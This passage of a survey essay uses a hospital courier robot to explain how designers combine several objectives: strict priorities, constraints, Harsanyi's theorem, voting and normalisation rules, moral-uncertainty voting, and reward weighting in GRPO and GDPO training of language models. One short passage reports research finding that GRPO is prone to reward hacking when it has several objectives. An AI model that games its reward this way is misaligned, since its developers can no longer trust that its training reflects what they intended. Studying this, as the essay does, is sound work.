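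When the renovation raises plan B's chance of success to 0.80, the multiplier rises to 0.80/0.15, or 5.33, which corresponds to a reward of 1.88 for the other ward's parcel. The robot can now follow plan B on one run in three and still be 90% reliable. A courier with a fixed reward of 5 would instead have gone from 95% to 80% reliability.

Sometimes no policy meets the constraint. If two lifts are out of order and the best achievable reliability is 85%, the method raises λ without limit. The other ward's parcel then counts for less and less, until the robot is in effect maximising its reliability, as it would under a strict priority. Other methods may report that there is no solution and leave the robot without a policy. The designer should decide in advance what the robot does in this case. For example, it could get as close to 90% as possible and use the social objective to break ties.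 Slack always leaves the robot with at least one policy, because the slack is measured from the best achievable reliability. With a slack of five points, the robot could go down to 80% that day, but it could also go down to 25% on a day when the best was 30%.

A minimum reliability also has some of the faults of slack. The robot gives up all of the first ward's reliability above 90% for any gain to the other ward, however small. Because the constraint applies to the average, the robot can meet it even though, on every seventh run, the first ward has a 40% chance of missing its parcel.

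Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise, as the courier does here, and may depend on where runs start. Suppose half the courier's runs start at the pharmacy and half at a laboratory, from which it can't do better than 85%. To average 90%, it must reach at least 95% on runs from the pharmacy. If the laboratory closes, 90% from the pharmacy is enough, so the courier takes more risks there although nothing about the pharmacy has changed. The designer can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each starting point, but the laboratory's minimum can then be no higher than 85%.

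### Is it irrational to refuse every trade?

A courier that always puts its own parcel first has no indifference point, so its preferences violate the continuity axiom. If the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe rational choice, those preferences are irrational.

One reply is that the theory can work without the continuity axiom. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, a list of numbers for each outcome can represent them. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the first number and uses the next only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over many steps. They also show that two numbers are enough if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it, and the other preferences satisfy the usual axioms. The first number then represents the probability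 of avoiding that outcome, and the second represents everything else.

They also prove that, with discounting, an agent with a strict priority always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness and is optimal from every starting point. A constraint can't guarantee this, because it violates the independence axiom as well as continuity. An agent with a strict priority is therefore coherent and, in this respect, easier to deal with than one with a constraint.

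It is unclear whether anybody has such strict preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priorities are appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. A hospital that gave deliveries strict priority would not let the robot wait for a bed to pass if waiting used up battery and made a breakdown even slightly more likely. The hospital might sincerely consider a patient's death worse than any other outcome, but it still accepts some risk of death whenever it sends an ambulance out in traffic.

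### When the order should change

In a recent method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the designer ranks all of an agent's values and the agent maximises them in that order. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a fixed order gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. Their example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning. The child's welfare matters more than the promise here, but most philosophers hold that the order of importance of such considerations can be reversed in other situations.

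The courier has the same problem. If its own ward's parcels always come first, it will deliver its own ward's printer paper before another ward's blood. If the other ward's parcels always come first, it will deliver that ward's printer paper before its own ward's blood.

A designer can answer this by making the order depend on the situation. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) provides a model and a planning method for such priorities, combined with slack. The courier could read the label on each parcel and put the more urgent one first. Or the designer could define the objectives differently, so that "urgent medical supplies" always come before "other goods", whichever ward they are for. Both solutions require the designer to list the relevant differences in advance, and neither helps when the number of deliveries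 matters. If one slightly urgent parcel comes before an ordinary delivery, it also comes before a hundred of them. Fixed weights don't change with the situation, but they could let the hundred ordinary deliveries outweigh the urgent one.

Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise where the agent's own task is ranked. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat the task as another ethical value, which can rank anywhere except first. If it ranks above some other value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value to complete its task. Knoks and Slavkovik think it more natural to treat the task as the agent's self-interest and rank it last, so that the agent chooses, among the morally best policies, the one that is best for its task. As ethical embedding showed, this can make the agent very unreliable at its task.

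### Agents that can't be paid to give way

Agents with strict priorities also respond differently to incentives. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) studies agents that care first about reaching a goal and only then about money, and that can offer each other payments before they act. In its opening example, two players each control a light switch. Player A wants B's light on, and player B wants both on. Turning A's light on costs A 5, while leaving it off costs 4. Since A doesn't care whether its own light is on, it leaves the light off, and B misses its goal. But if B offers to pay 3 of the 5, A turns the light on, and both reach their goals. Any offer above 1 would have been enough.

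The payment works because A's goal isn't at stake. If turning on its own light had kept A from achieving its goal, no payment would have persuaded it. In the hospital, the second ward could pay the courier to take one of two equally reliable routes, but not to give up even a tenth of a percentage point of reliability. The hospital would have the same problem if it charged robots for using the emergency lift, because a courier that was slightly more reliable with the lift would use it at any price.

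Such an agent will also pay others any amount to reach its goal. In ordinary games with three or more players, a stable outcome remains stable when players can offer each other payments. Turrini shows that this is no longer true when players have goals, because a player whose goal depends on another's help will offer whatever it takes to get that help. A courier that could spend the hospital's money this way would need a spending limit.

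It may be good that no lower-priority reward, however large, can make the courier abandon a blood delivery. If the hospital wants to keep robots out of the emergency lift, it can rank that rule above the delivery instead of penalizing use of the lift. This works for rules the hospital thinks of in advance, but if the hospital overlooks one, it can't correct the oversight with a small penalty.

A strict priority can even leave several agents without an equilibrium. Suppose a courier can get through only in the corridor that a cleaning robot chooses, while the cleaner can finish only if the courier is in the other one. If they cared only about these goals, each could toss a fair coin to pick a corridor, and neither could do better by changing its behaviour. But suppose one corridor takes the courier less effort. When the cleaner tosses a coin, the courier is equally likely to succeed in either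 corridor, so it always takes the easier one. The cleaner then avoids that corridor, the courier follows, and they never settle. Turrini proves that a game with this structure has no equilibrium, even when the players can randomise.

His own solution is to add a finite "boost" to the payoff of every outcome in which a player reaches its goal, large enough to keep those outcomes above all the others. An equilibrium then always exists if players can randomise. Like the bonus K in GUBS, the size of the boost also determines how much risk a player will take to reach its goal. One common formula sets the boost according to the cost of the player's worst possible outcome. With that formula, a player can raise its utility from reaching its goal by promising to pay the others a large sum in a disaster that it expects never to happen.

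## How can the aims of several stakeholders be put on one scale?

Whether the hospital uses weights, priorities or constraints, it has to decide how much each ward counts. When the wards disagree about a policy, the simplest way to combine their views is to express each ward's preferences as numbers and add them up. The best-known argument for adding them is in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

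### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people, with three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, of which gambles are better for the group, satisfies them too.
- If everybody finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, then A is at least as good overall. If somebody also finds A strictly better, then A is better overall.

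It follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

By the third assumption, two gambles are equally good overall if everybody is indifferent between them, so the overall value can depend only on the individual expected utilities. A coin toss between two gambles gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, and by the second assumption its overall value is also the average of the two gambles' overall values. The overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, perhaps with a constant added, because only such a sum preserves averages.

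The theorem doesn't provide the weights. Greaves therefore concludes that it supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest total well-being. A hospital that accepts all three assumptions can still set the reward for the other ward's parcel at 5, 6 or any other positive number.

The assumptions can also be disputed. Suppose one dose of a drug is left and two wards need it equally. With equal weights, giving it to the first ward, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have the same value. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Anyone who agrees must reject the second assumption, because under expected utility theory a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than either.

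The economist Amartya Sen objected to the interpretation of the result. If a patient is indifferent between surgery at noon and a coin toss between nine o'clock and five, her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for noon is exactly halfway between the other two. But noon may be nearly as bad for her as five, and she may rank it as high as the coin toss only because she dislikes gambling. On Sen's view, the sum of these utilities may not be the sum of people's well-being, and the overall good could be a non-linear function of well-being, such as one that gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

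In 1977, Harsanyi replied to Sen that anyone who always maximises a weighted sum of these utilities is a utilitarian, whatever they call the numbers. Greaves, who quotes the exchange, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so he had no separate quantity to confuse with utility. Sen accepts that the assumptions lead to a linear combination of utilities, but neither side establishes how much each person should count, which matters more to a designer than this dispute.

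### Ann, Ben and an option nobody wants

The weights are missing because a person's utilities have no natural unit. If 10 for a delivery and 0 for none represent a ward's preferences, then so do 20 and 0, or 110 and 100. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards never changes which policy is best for that person, but may change which policy has the highest total across people. Observing people's behavior can't show which numbers to use, because they would behave the same way under either set.

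A natural response is to normalise the numbers, or convert them to a common scale. Suppose Ann scores option X at 1 and option Y at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Ben scores X at 40 and Y at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw scores | 1 + 40 = 41 | 0 + 50 = 50 | Y |
| Divide each score by its full scale | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | X |
| Stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |
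| Do the same after adding option Z | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | X |

Ann and Ben both score option Z at 0, so neither prefers it to X or Y. But adding Z widens Ben's range from 10 points to 50, so his preference for Y over X shrinks from his whole range to a fifth of it. Ann's range stays the same, and X wins.

The courier's plans behave in the same way. Plan A delivers 95% of the first ward's parcels and none of the second's, and plan B delivers 60% of each. If the hospital rescales each ward's scores so that the worse plan gets 0 and the better plan gets 1, then adds them, the plans tie, as always happens when two people disagree about two options. If the hospital includes a third plan, in which the robot stays parked and delivers nothing, plan A scores 0.95/0.95 + 0 = 1 and plan B scores 0.60/0.95 + 0.60/0.60 = 1.63. Adding the option to stay parked therefore breaks the tie in favor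 of plan B, the less reliable plan.

Dividing by the full scale avoids this problem, but it assumes that Ann's 1 and Ben's 100 mean the same thing. Ann may use the top of her scale for anything she likes, while Ben saves the top of his for matters of life and death.

### Can anyone compare two people's utilities?

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing levels of utility, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben, from comparing differences, such as whether Ann would gain more from a concert ticket than Ben would. Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires only comparable differences, because adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities raises every option's total by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparable levels.

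The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential opponent of all comparisons of satisfaction between people. A person can introspect on their own satisfaction but has only indirect evidence of anyone else's. Harsanyi answers that differences between people have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws involved, we could work out anybody's utility from their situation and these characteristics. In practice we have to estimate, and we'll make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he argues that an estimate can be wrong without being meaningless. He thinks the comparisons are manageable for ordinary pleasures and calamities, but perhaps impossible for pleasures such as the enjoyment of esoteric art.

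Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparing happiness between people. Its unit, taken from the economist Francis Edgeworth, is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This gives every person a unit, but someone who notices finer differences would count for more.

A hospital can sometimes avoid the question by comparing something it can measure, such as minutes of delay. The philosopher John Rawls did something similar. Harsanyi reports that Rawls first seemed to identify the worst-off person by their utility, and later by their share of "primary goods", such as income and rights, which people need whatever their plans. But measured goods leave out differences in need. A ten-minute delay may matter far more in an operating theatre than in an office.

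### Rules that protect the worst-off

Even with comparable numbers, the hospital doesn't have to add them. Suppose three wards share the courier, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the numbers of parcels, out of every hundred, that reach each ward on time. Assume a parcel is worth the same to each of them. Let u₍₁₎ be the lowest of the three numbers, u₍₂₎ the middle one and u₍₃₎ the highest. Four common rules then maximise different quantities:

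- The sum: u₁ + u₂ + u₃.
- The Nash product: u₁ × u₂ × u₃.
- A generalised Gini function, which gives larger weights to people who are worse off, such as 3u₍₁₎ + 2u₍₂₎ + u₍₃₎.
- Worst-off first: u₍₁₎, with u₍₂₎ and then u₍₃₎ used only to break ties.

| Plan | Wards A, B, C | Sum | Nash product | Gini function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 10 | 210 | 100,000 | 330 | 10 |
| 2 | 90, 80, 30 | 200 | 216,000 | 340 | 30 |
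| 3 | 60, 60, 55 | 175 | 198,000 | 345 | 55 |
| 4 | 56, 56, 56 | 168 | 175,616 | 336 | 56 |

Each rule selects a different plan. The sum leaves ward C with 10 parcels in a hundred, because the other two wards gain more than it loses. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, so it ranks plan 2 above plan 1 because ward C's deliveries triple while the others fall by 10% and 20%. The Gini function selects a plan that delivers 25 fewer parcels in total but raises ward C from 30 to 55. Worst-off first goes further and takes four parcels from each of two wards to give the third ward one more. It gives the worst-off ward strict priority, so any gain there, however small, outweighs any loss elsewhere.

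The Gini weights 3, 2 and 1 are a choice, like any other weights, and so are the larger caring coefficients that Alamdari and colleagues suggest for people who are worse off.

The Nash product has an advantage when units are arbitrary, because making all of one ward's numbers ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and leaves the choice the same. But the choice does depend on where each person's zero is. With Ann and Ben's raw scores, X has a product of 1 × 40 = 40 and Y has 0 × 50 = 0, so X wins. If Ann had scored the options 11 and 10, the products would be 440 and 500, and Y would win. The designer therefore has to choose a meaningful zero, such as what each ward would get without the robot.

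Harsanyi and Rawls both defended their rules by imagining someone choosing without knowing which member of society they will be. Harsanyi gives this person an equal chance of being anyone and has them maximise expected utility. With an equal chance of being any of the three wards, they would expect 70 parcels under plan 1 and 56 under plan 4, so they choose plan 1. Rawls argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and wouldn't gamble with something they couldn't bear to lose, so they would make the worst position as good as possible. Greaves calls Rawls's decision rule highly non-standard. It's easier to defend for choosing a society's basic institutions, as Rawls intended, because a bad result there can ruin a life. For a courier, it seems reasonable if ward C would otherwise run out of blood, but excessive if the parcels contain printer paper.

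The last three rules also handle chance differently from the sum. With the single dose of the drug, worst-off first ranks a coin toss above giving the dose to either ward if the rule is applied to expected results, since each ward then has a 50% chance of getting the dose. If it is applied to actual results, the coin toss is no better than giving the dose to either ward, because one ward still gets nothing.

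### Voting instead of adding

Voting needs no common scale, because each person only has to rank the options. But a ranking doesn't show how much people stand to lose. Under plan 1, ward C gets 10 parcels in every hundred, yet the plan wins a majority vote because wards A and B both rank it first.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) includes an example with 23 voters and three options:

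| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If each person votes for their favourite, B wins with nine votes. In pairwise votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. But if A drops out, B beats C by 13 to 10. Whether B or C wins therefore depends on whether A is included, even though A doesn't win, just as the choice between X and Y depended on Z.

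The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that this kind of problem is unavoidable. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfy both conditions.

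The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum because a weighted sum uses more than rankings. If the weights and utilities stay the same, adding an option can't reverse the order of two others. With the Borda count or normalisation to a range, a new option can reverse that order by changing the numbers these methods use.

### Giving ethical theories a say

The same problem arises when a designer isn't sure which ethical theory an agent should follow. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence, meaning the designer's degree of belief that it is correct. The simplest method multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results. If one theory's rewards are restated in millionths of the original unit, the numbers become a million times larger and that theory alone determines what the agent does.

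"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" proposes that a moral theory's influence should be proportional to the agent's credence in it, whatever the scale of the theory's rewards. In the paper's first method, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole run. A learning program for each theory can cast these votes for or against any action at any step, and tries to get the best result for that theory. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total.

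They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism counts every harm, while their simple version of deontology, a family of theories based on rules, counts only harm the agent causes. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won whether X was small or large. Each theory had only one decision to vote on, so it used all its votes however much was at stake. When a run contained two decisions and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories sometimes saved votes for it, which made the result somewhat more sensitive to X.

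Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the second-best option under both theories when X is large. But Nash voting almost never selected it, because slightly more credence in one theory was enough to let that theory's top option win. Training was also often unstable.

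Their second method, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from each theory's preferences. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward that the theory expects after action a, μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ typically varies between actions. Dividing by σᵢ removes the effect of each theory's reward scale. With X = 10 and a credence of 0.5 in each theory, applying the formula to this one decision gives about 0.49 for diverting the trolley, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing the man, so the agent compromises by diverting the trolley.

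However, this method can be affected by irrelevant options, which neither theory would ever choose. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" button to the first trolley problem, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. For a single decision with X = 10, the agent diverts the trolley if the credence of utilitarianism is above 50% when there is no button, but the credence has to be above 77% when there is one. The button makes utilitarianism's scores vary so widely that the difference between one victim and ten is small by comparison.

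Variance voting is still a weighted sum, with a weight of Cᵢ/σᵢ for each theory. The value of σᵢ depends on the situations the agent meets and the actions open to it, not on the designer's choice. If a hospital used the method to combine its wards' aims, changing the building could change their relative weights.

### Voting over policies

Even in a small environment, an agent has far too many possible policies for stakeholders to vote on a list of them. Alamdari and colleagues solve this in *Policy Aggregation* by describing each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. These descriptions form a geometric shape, and every point in it corresponds to a policy. A policy's rank for a stakeholder is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies the stakeholder likes less. Doubling all of a stakeholder's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't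 change this share.

Several voting rules can then be applied to policies. In the Borda count, the agent adds up each policy's ranks. In approval voting, a stakeholder approves of every policy that ranks above a threshold, such as 90%, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Another rule protects minorities by letting each of n stakeholders in turn strike out the 1/n of policies they like least.

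The rule that did best on fairness, max-quantile, maximizes the lowest rank that any stakeholder gives the chosen policy. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many stakeholders there are, some policy always ranks at or above 1/e, or about 37%, for all of them. By a known theorem in geometry, the centre of the shape is such a policy. The centre doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so their algorithm looks for a policy with a higher guarantee. No guarantee better than 1/e holds in every environment, because each stakeholder may want a different action.

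They compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where an inspector can check one at a time to prevent incidents. The stakeholders cared about different warehouses, and each one's penalties were multiplied by a random number. Among five stakeholders, the largest of these numbers could be up to 20 times the smallest. They measured each stakeholder's result on a scale from the worst possible policy for that person to the best. A Gini index of 0 means equal results, and a higher Nash welfare (here the geometric mean of the results) is better.

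| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The worst-off-first rule does badly because a stakeholder with large penalties looks worst off even when the inspector is already protecting their warehouse. But the test assumes that the multipliers don't reflect real differences in how bad an incident is for each stakeholder. If an incident really were 20 times as bad for one stakeholder, a rule that ignored this would ignore the most important fact. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of normalising the returns and then adding them.

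Ranks by volume also depend on which policies are possible. If the hospital opened a wing full of useless routes, familiar policies would rise in everyone's ranking, though not necessarily by the same amount. Another difficulty is that finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, so no known method is fast in every case. Alamdari and colleagues still found practical solutions with standard optimisation software.

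### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that it can be a mistake to give each stakeholder's utility a fixed weight when people assign different probabilities.

In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives their utilities equal fixed weights, it always splits the cake, and each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet.

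A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy has to evaluate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs. After the robot makes some observations, it must also multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned to those observations. When the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. Over time, priority shifts to whoever predicts the robot's observations better. If the two share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version, also presents the result as an extension of Harsanyi's.

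Whether the robot should follow this rule is less clear. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On that view, the third assumption of Harsanyi's theorem should not apply when people agree for incompatible reasons.

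Critch assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But two wards that disagree about how often a lift breaks down could check the maintenance log, and it would be odd to give one of them more deliveries for having guessed better. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, since a robot that serves only Alice satisfies it. Alice and Bob would still have to bargain over the initial weights.

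### Reasons to exaggerate

All these methods require information about what people want, which people may have a reason to misreport. A hospital ward, for example, could label every parcel urgent. If raw scores are summed, Ben can win by multiplying his scores by ten. Normalising prevents that, but Ben can still affect the result by misreporting his score for one option. When Ann and Ben choose among X, Y and Z, Ben's honest scores of 40, 50 and 0 lead to X. If he claims that X is worth nothing to him, his normalised scores become 0, 1 and 0, and Y ties with X.

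The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voting has the same weakness. Under any non-random rule that can choose any of at least three options and isn't a dictatorship, somebody can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely. Critch notes that people bargaining over a shared machine may also overstate how well they would do without an agreement, or misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to them.

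A budget discourages exaggeration. If each ward can mark only ten parcels a week as urgent, it has a reason to save the label for parcels that matter. But a ward with labels left on Sunday night will use them on anything. Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting is based on the same idea and has the same limitation. Variance voting avoids the problem by calculating preferences directly, which is possible for an ethical theory written as a program but not for a person. Inferring a ward's preferences from its behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a ward that knows the robot is watching can change its behaviour.

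### Who decides who counts

Much current work on these questions is called pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems respond to people with different values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the voting rules implicit in existing training methods. In the usual method for language models, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer that predicts their choices. This treats disagreement as random error around a single true score. But with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by a form of Borda count, which scores each answer by the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

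If the 23 voters were comparing answers A, B and C, the reward model would therefore score C highest, even though 13 voters prefer B to C. Developers often replace the individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair. The method then ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. A, B and C each win one, so they would tie.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the result. Suppose a paraphrase of C is added, and people are evenly split between the two versions. The average number of voters who prefer C to an alternative falls from 12.5 to 12.2, while the average for B rises from 12 to 12.3, so B now has the highest score. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce paraphrases, and that the number in the data has little to do with what people want.

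It also matters whose views a system represents. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) discusses three established approaches to pluralism. A system can present a range of reasonable views, let users steer it towards particular values, or match the distribution of views in a population. To match a population, someone must decide whether it is the whole world, a local community or a group of experts, and whether to correct for groups that have had little influence. The paper argues that these are policy choices that a statistical method cannot settle. It suggests that a system should represent people by their roles, such as clinician or patient advocate, and record whose views it used and how it weighted them. Ratto and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system.

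In the hospital, the stakeholders might include the wards, patients waiting in corridors, the porter whose work the robot changes, and whoever pays for the robot. The way the hospital divides people into groups can also decide the outcome. When it rescaled each ward's scores to the range of plans A and B, the plans tied. If it split the second ward into two units with the same preferences and gave each unit the same weight as a ward, plan B would win by 2 to 1, even though the patients and parcels would be the same.

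## Does the problem appear in language models trained on several rewards?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to shape its answers. They usually want answers to be correct, helpful and harmless, and sometimes also short or in a set format. Each aim gets its own reward, and the simplest way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. A program may check them for correctness, and a second language model may score them for helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO multiplies each of an answer's rewards by its weight and adds the results. To get the answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average total from the answer's total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the totals vary. Training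 makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

### The weight that is set and the weight that acts

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are harmless, and harmlessness has a weight of 100. Every total rises by 100, but so does the average, so the weight doesn't change the advantages. A reward influences training only if it varies between the sampled answers, and its influence depends on its weight multiplied by that variation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO is biased towards rewards with high variance, which makes it prone to reward hacking when there are several objectives. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a high-variance reward can dominate even when the others have substantial weights.

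The weight can also cancel out if only one reward varies within a group, because doubling its weight doubles both the differences between the answers' rewards and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold range, and the size of the advantages showed no trend as the weight changed.

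An example shows how much the order of the steps matters. A model writes four answers to a question about household chemicals. One reward scores helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the other is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. Both weights are 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Advantage if the sum is normalised | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
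| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |

Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.24 here, compared with 0.5 for harmlessness, so the first method favours answer 1, which is harmful, over answer 2. The second method gives both rewards the same spread before adding them, and it strongly favours answer 2.

Normalising each reward first is the same as dividing its weight by its standard deviation. In this group, that raises the value of a harmless answer from 1 point of helpfulness to about 4.5. But this value changes from prompt to prompt. If the helpfulness scores were 5.3, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.7, the last column would be the same, although harmlessness would now be worth only 0.45 points. Normalising each reward first would favour the harmful answer 1 over the harmless answer 4 for a gain of 0.6 points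 of helpfulness, whereas normalising the sum would favour answer 4. Variance voting between ethical theories had the same weakness, because a theory's influence depended on which options were available.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images, points out that two answers with equal weighted totals can get different advantages when each reward is normalised first. It counts this as a benefit because the training signal keeps more detail. That is reasonable if the weights were a rough guess, but if the designer chose them from carefully considered indifference points, answers with equal totals are equally good and training should treat them alike.

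### GDPO and its results

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), mainly at Nvidia, propose normalising each reward separately before combining the rewards. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, multiplies the normalised rewards by the designer's weights and adds them up. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that the advantages don't grow as more rewards are added.

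They mainly criticize GRPO for losing information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each is scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer earns both rewards. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer earns both, so the better answer has a stronger effect.

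Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work as described. Two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. Each answer's rewards total 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights these advantages cancel exactly when added.

They compared the methods on three kinds of task. The first was calling software tools, with one reward between −3 and 3 for making the right call and another of 0 or 1 for the right format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and formatting by 0.6. They also tried GRPO without dividing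 by the standard deviation. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but the model never learned the format.

On programming problems, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points when models were rewarded for passing tests and keeping answers short. With an added reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

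The mathematics experiments are the most useful here, because the two rewards compete. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
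| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

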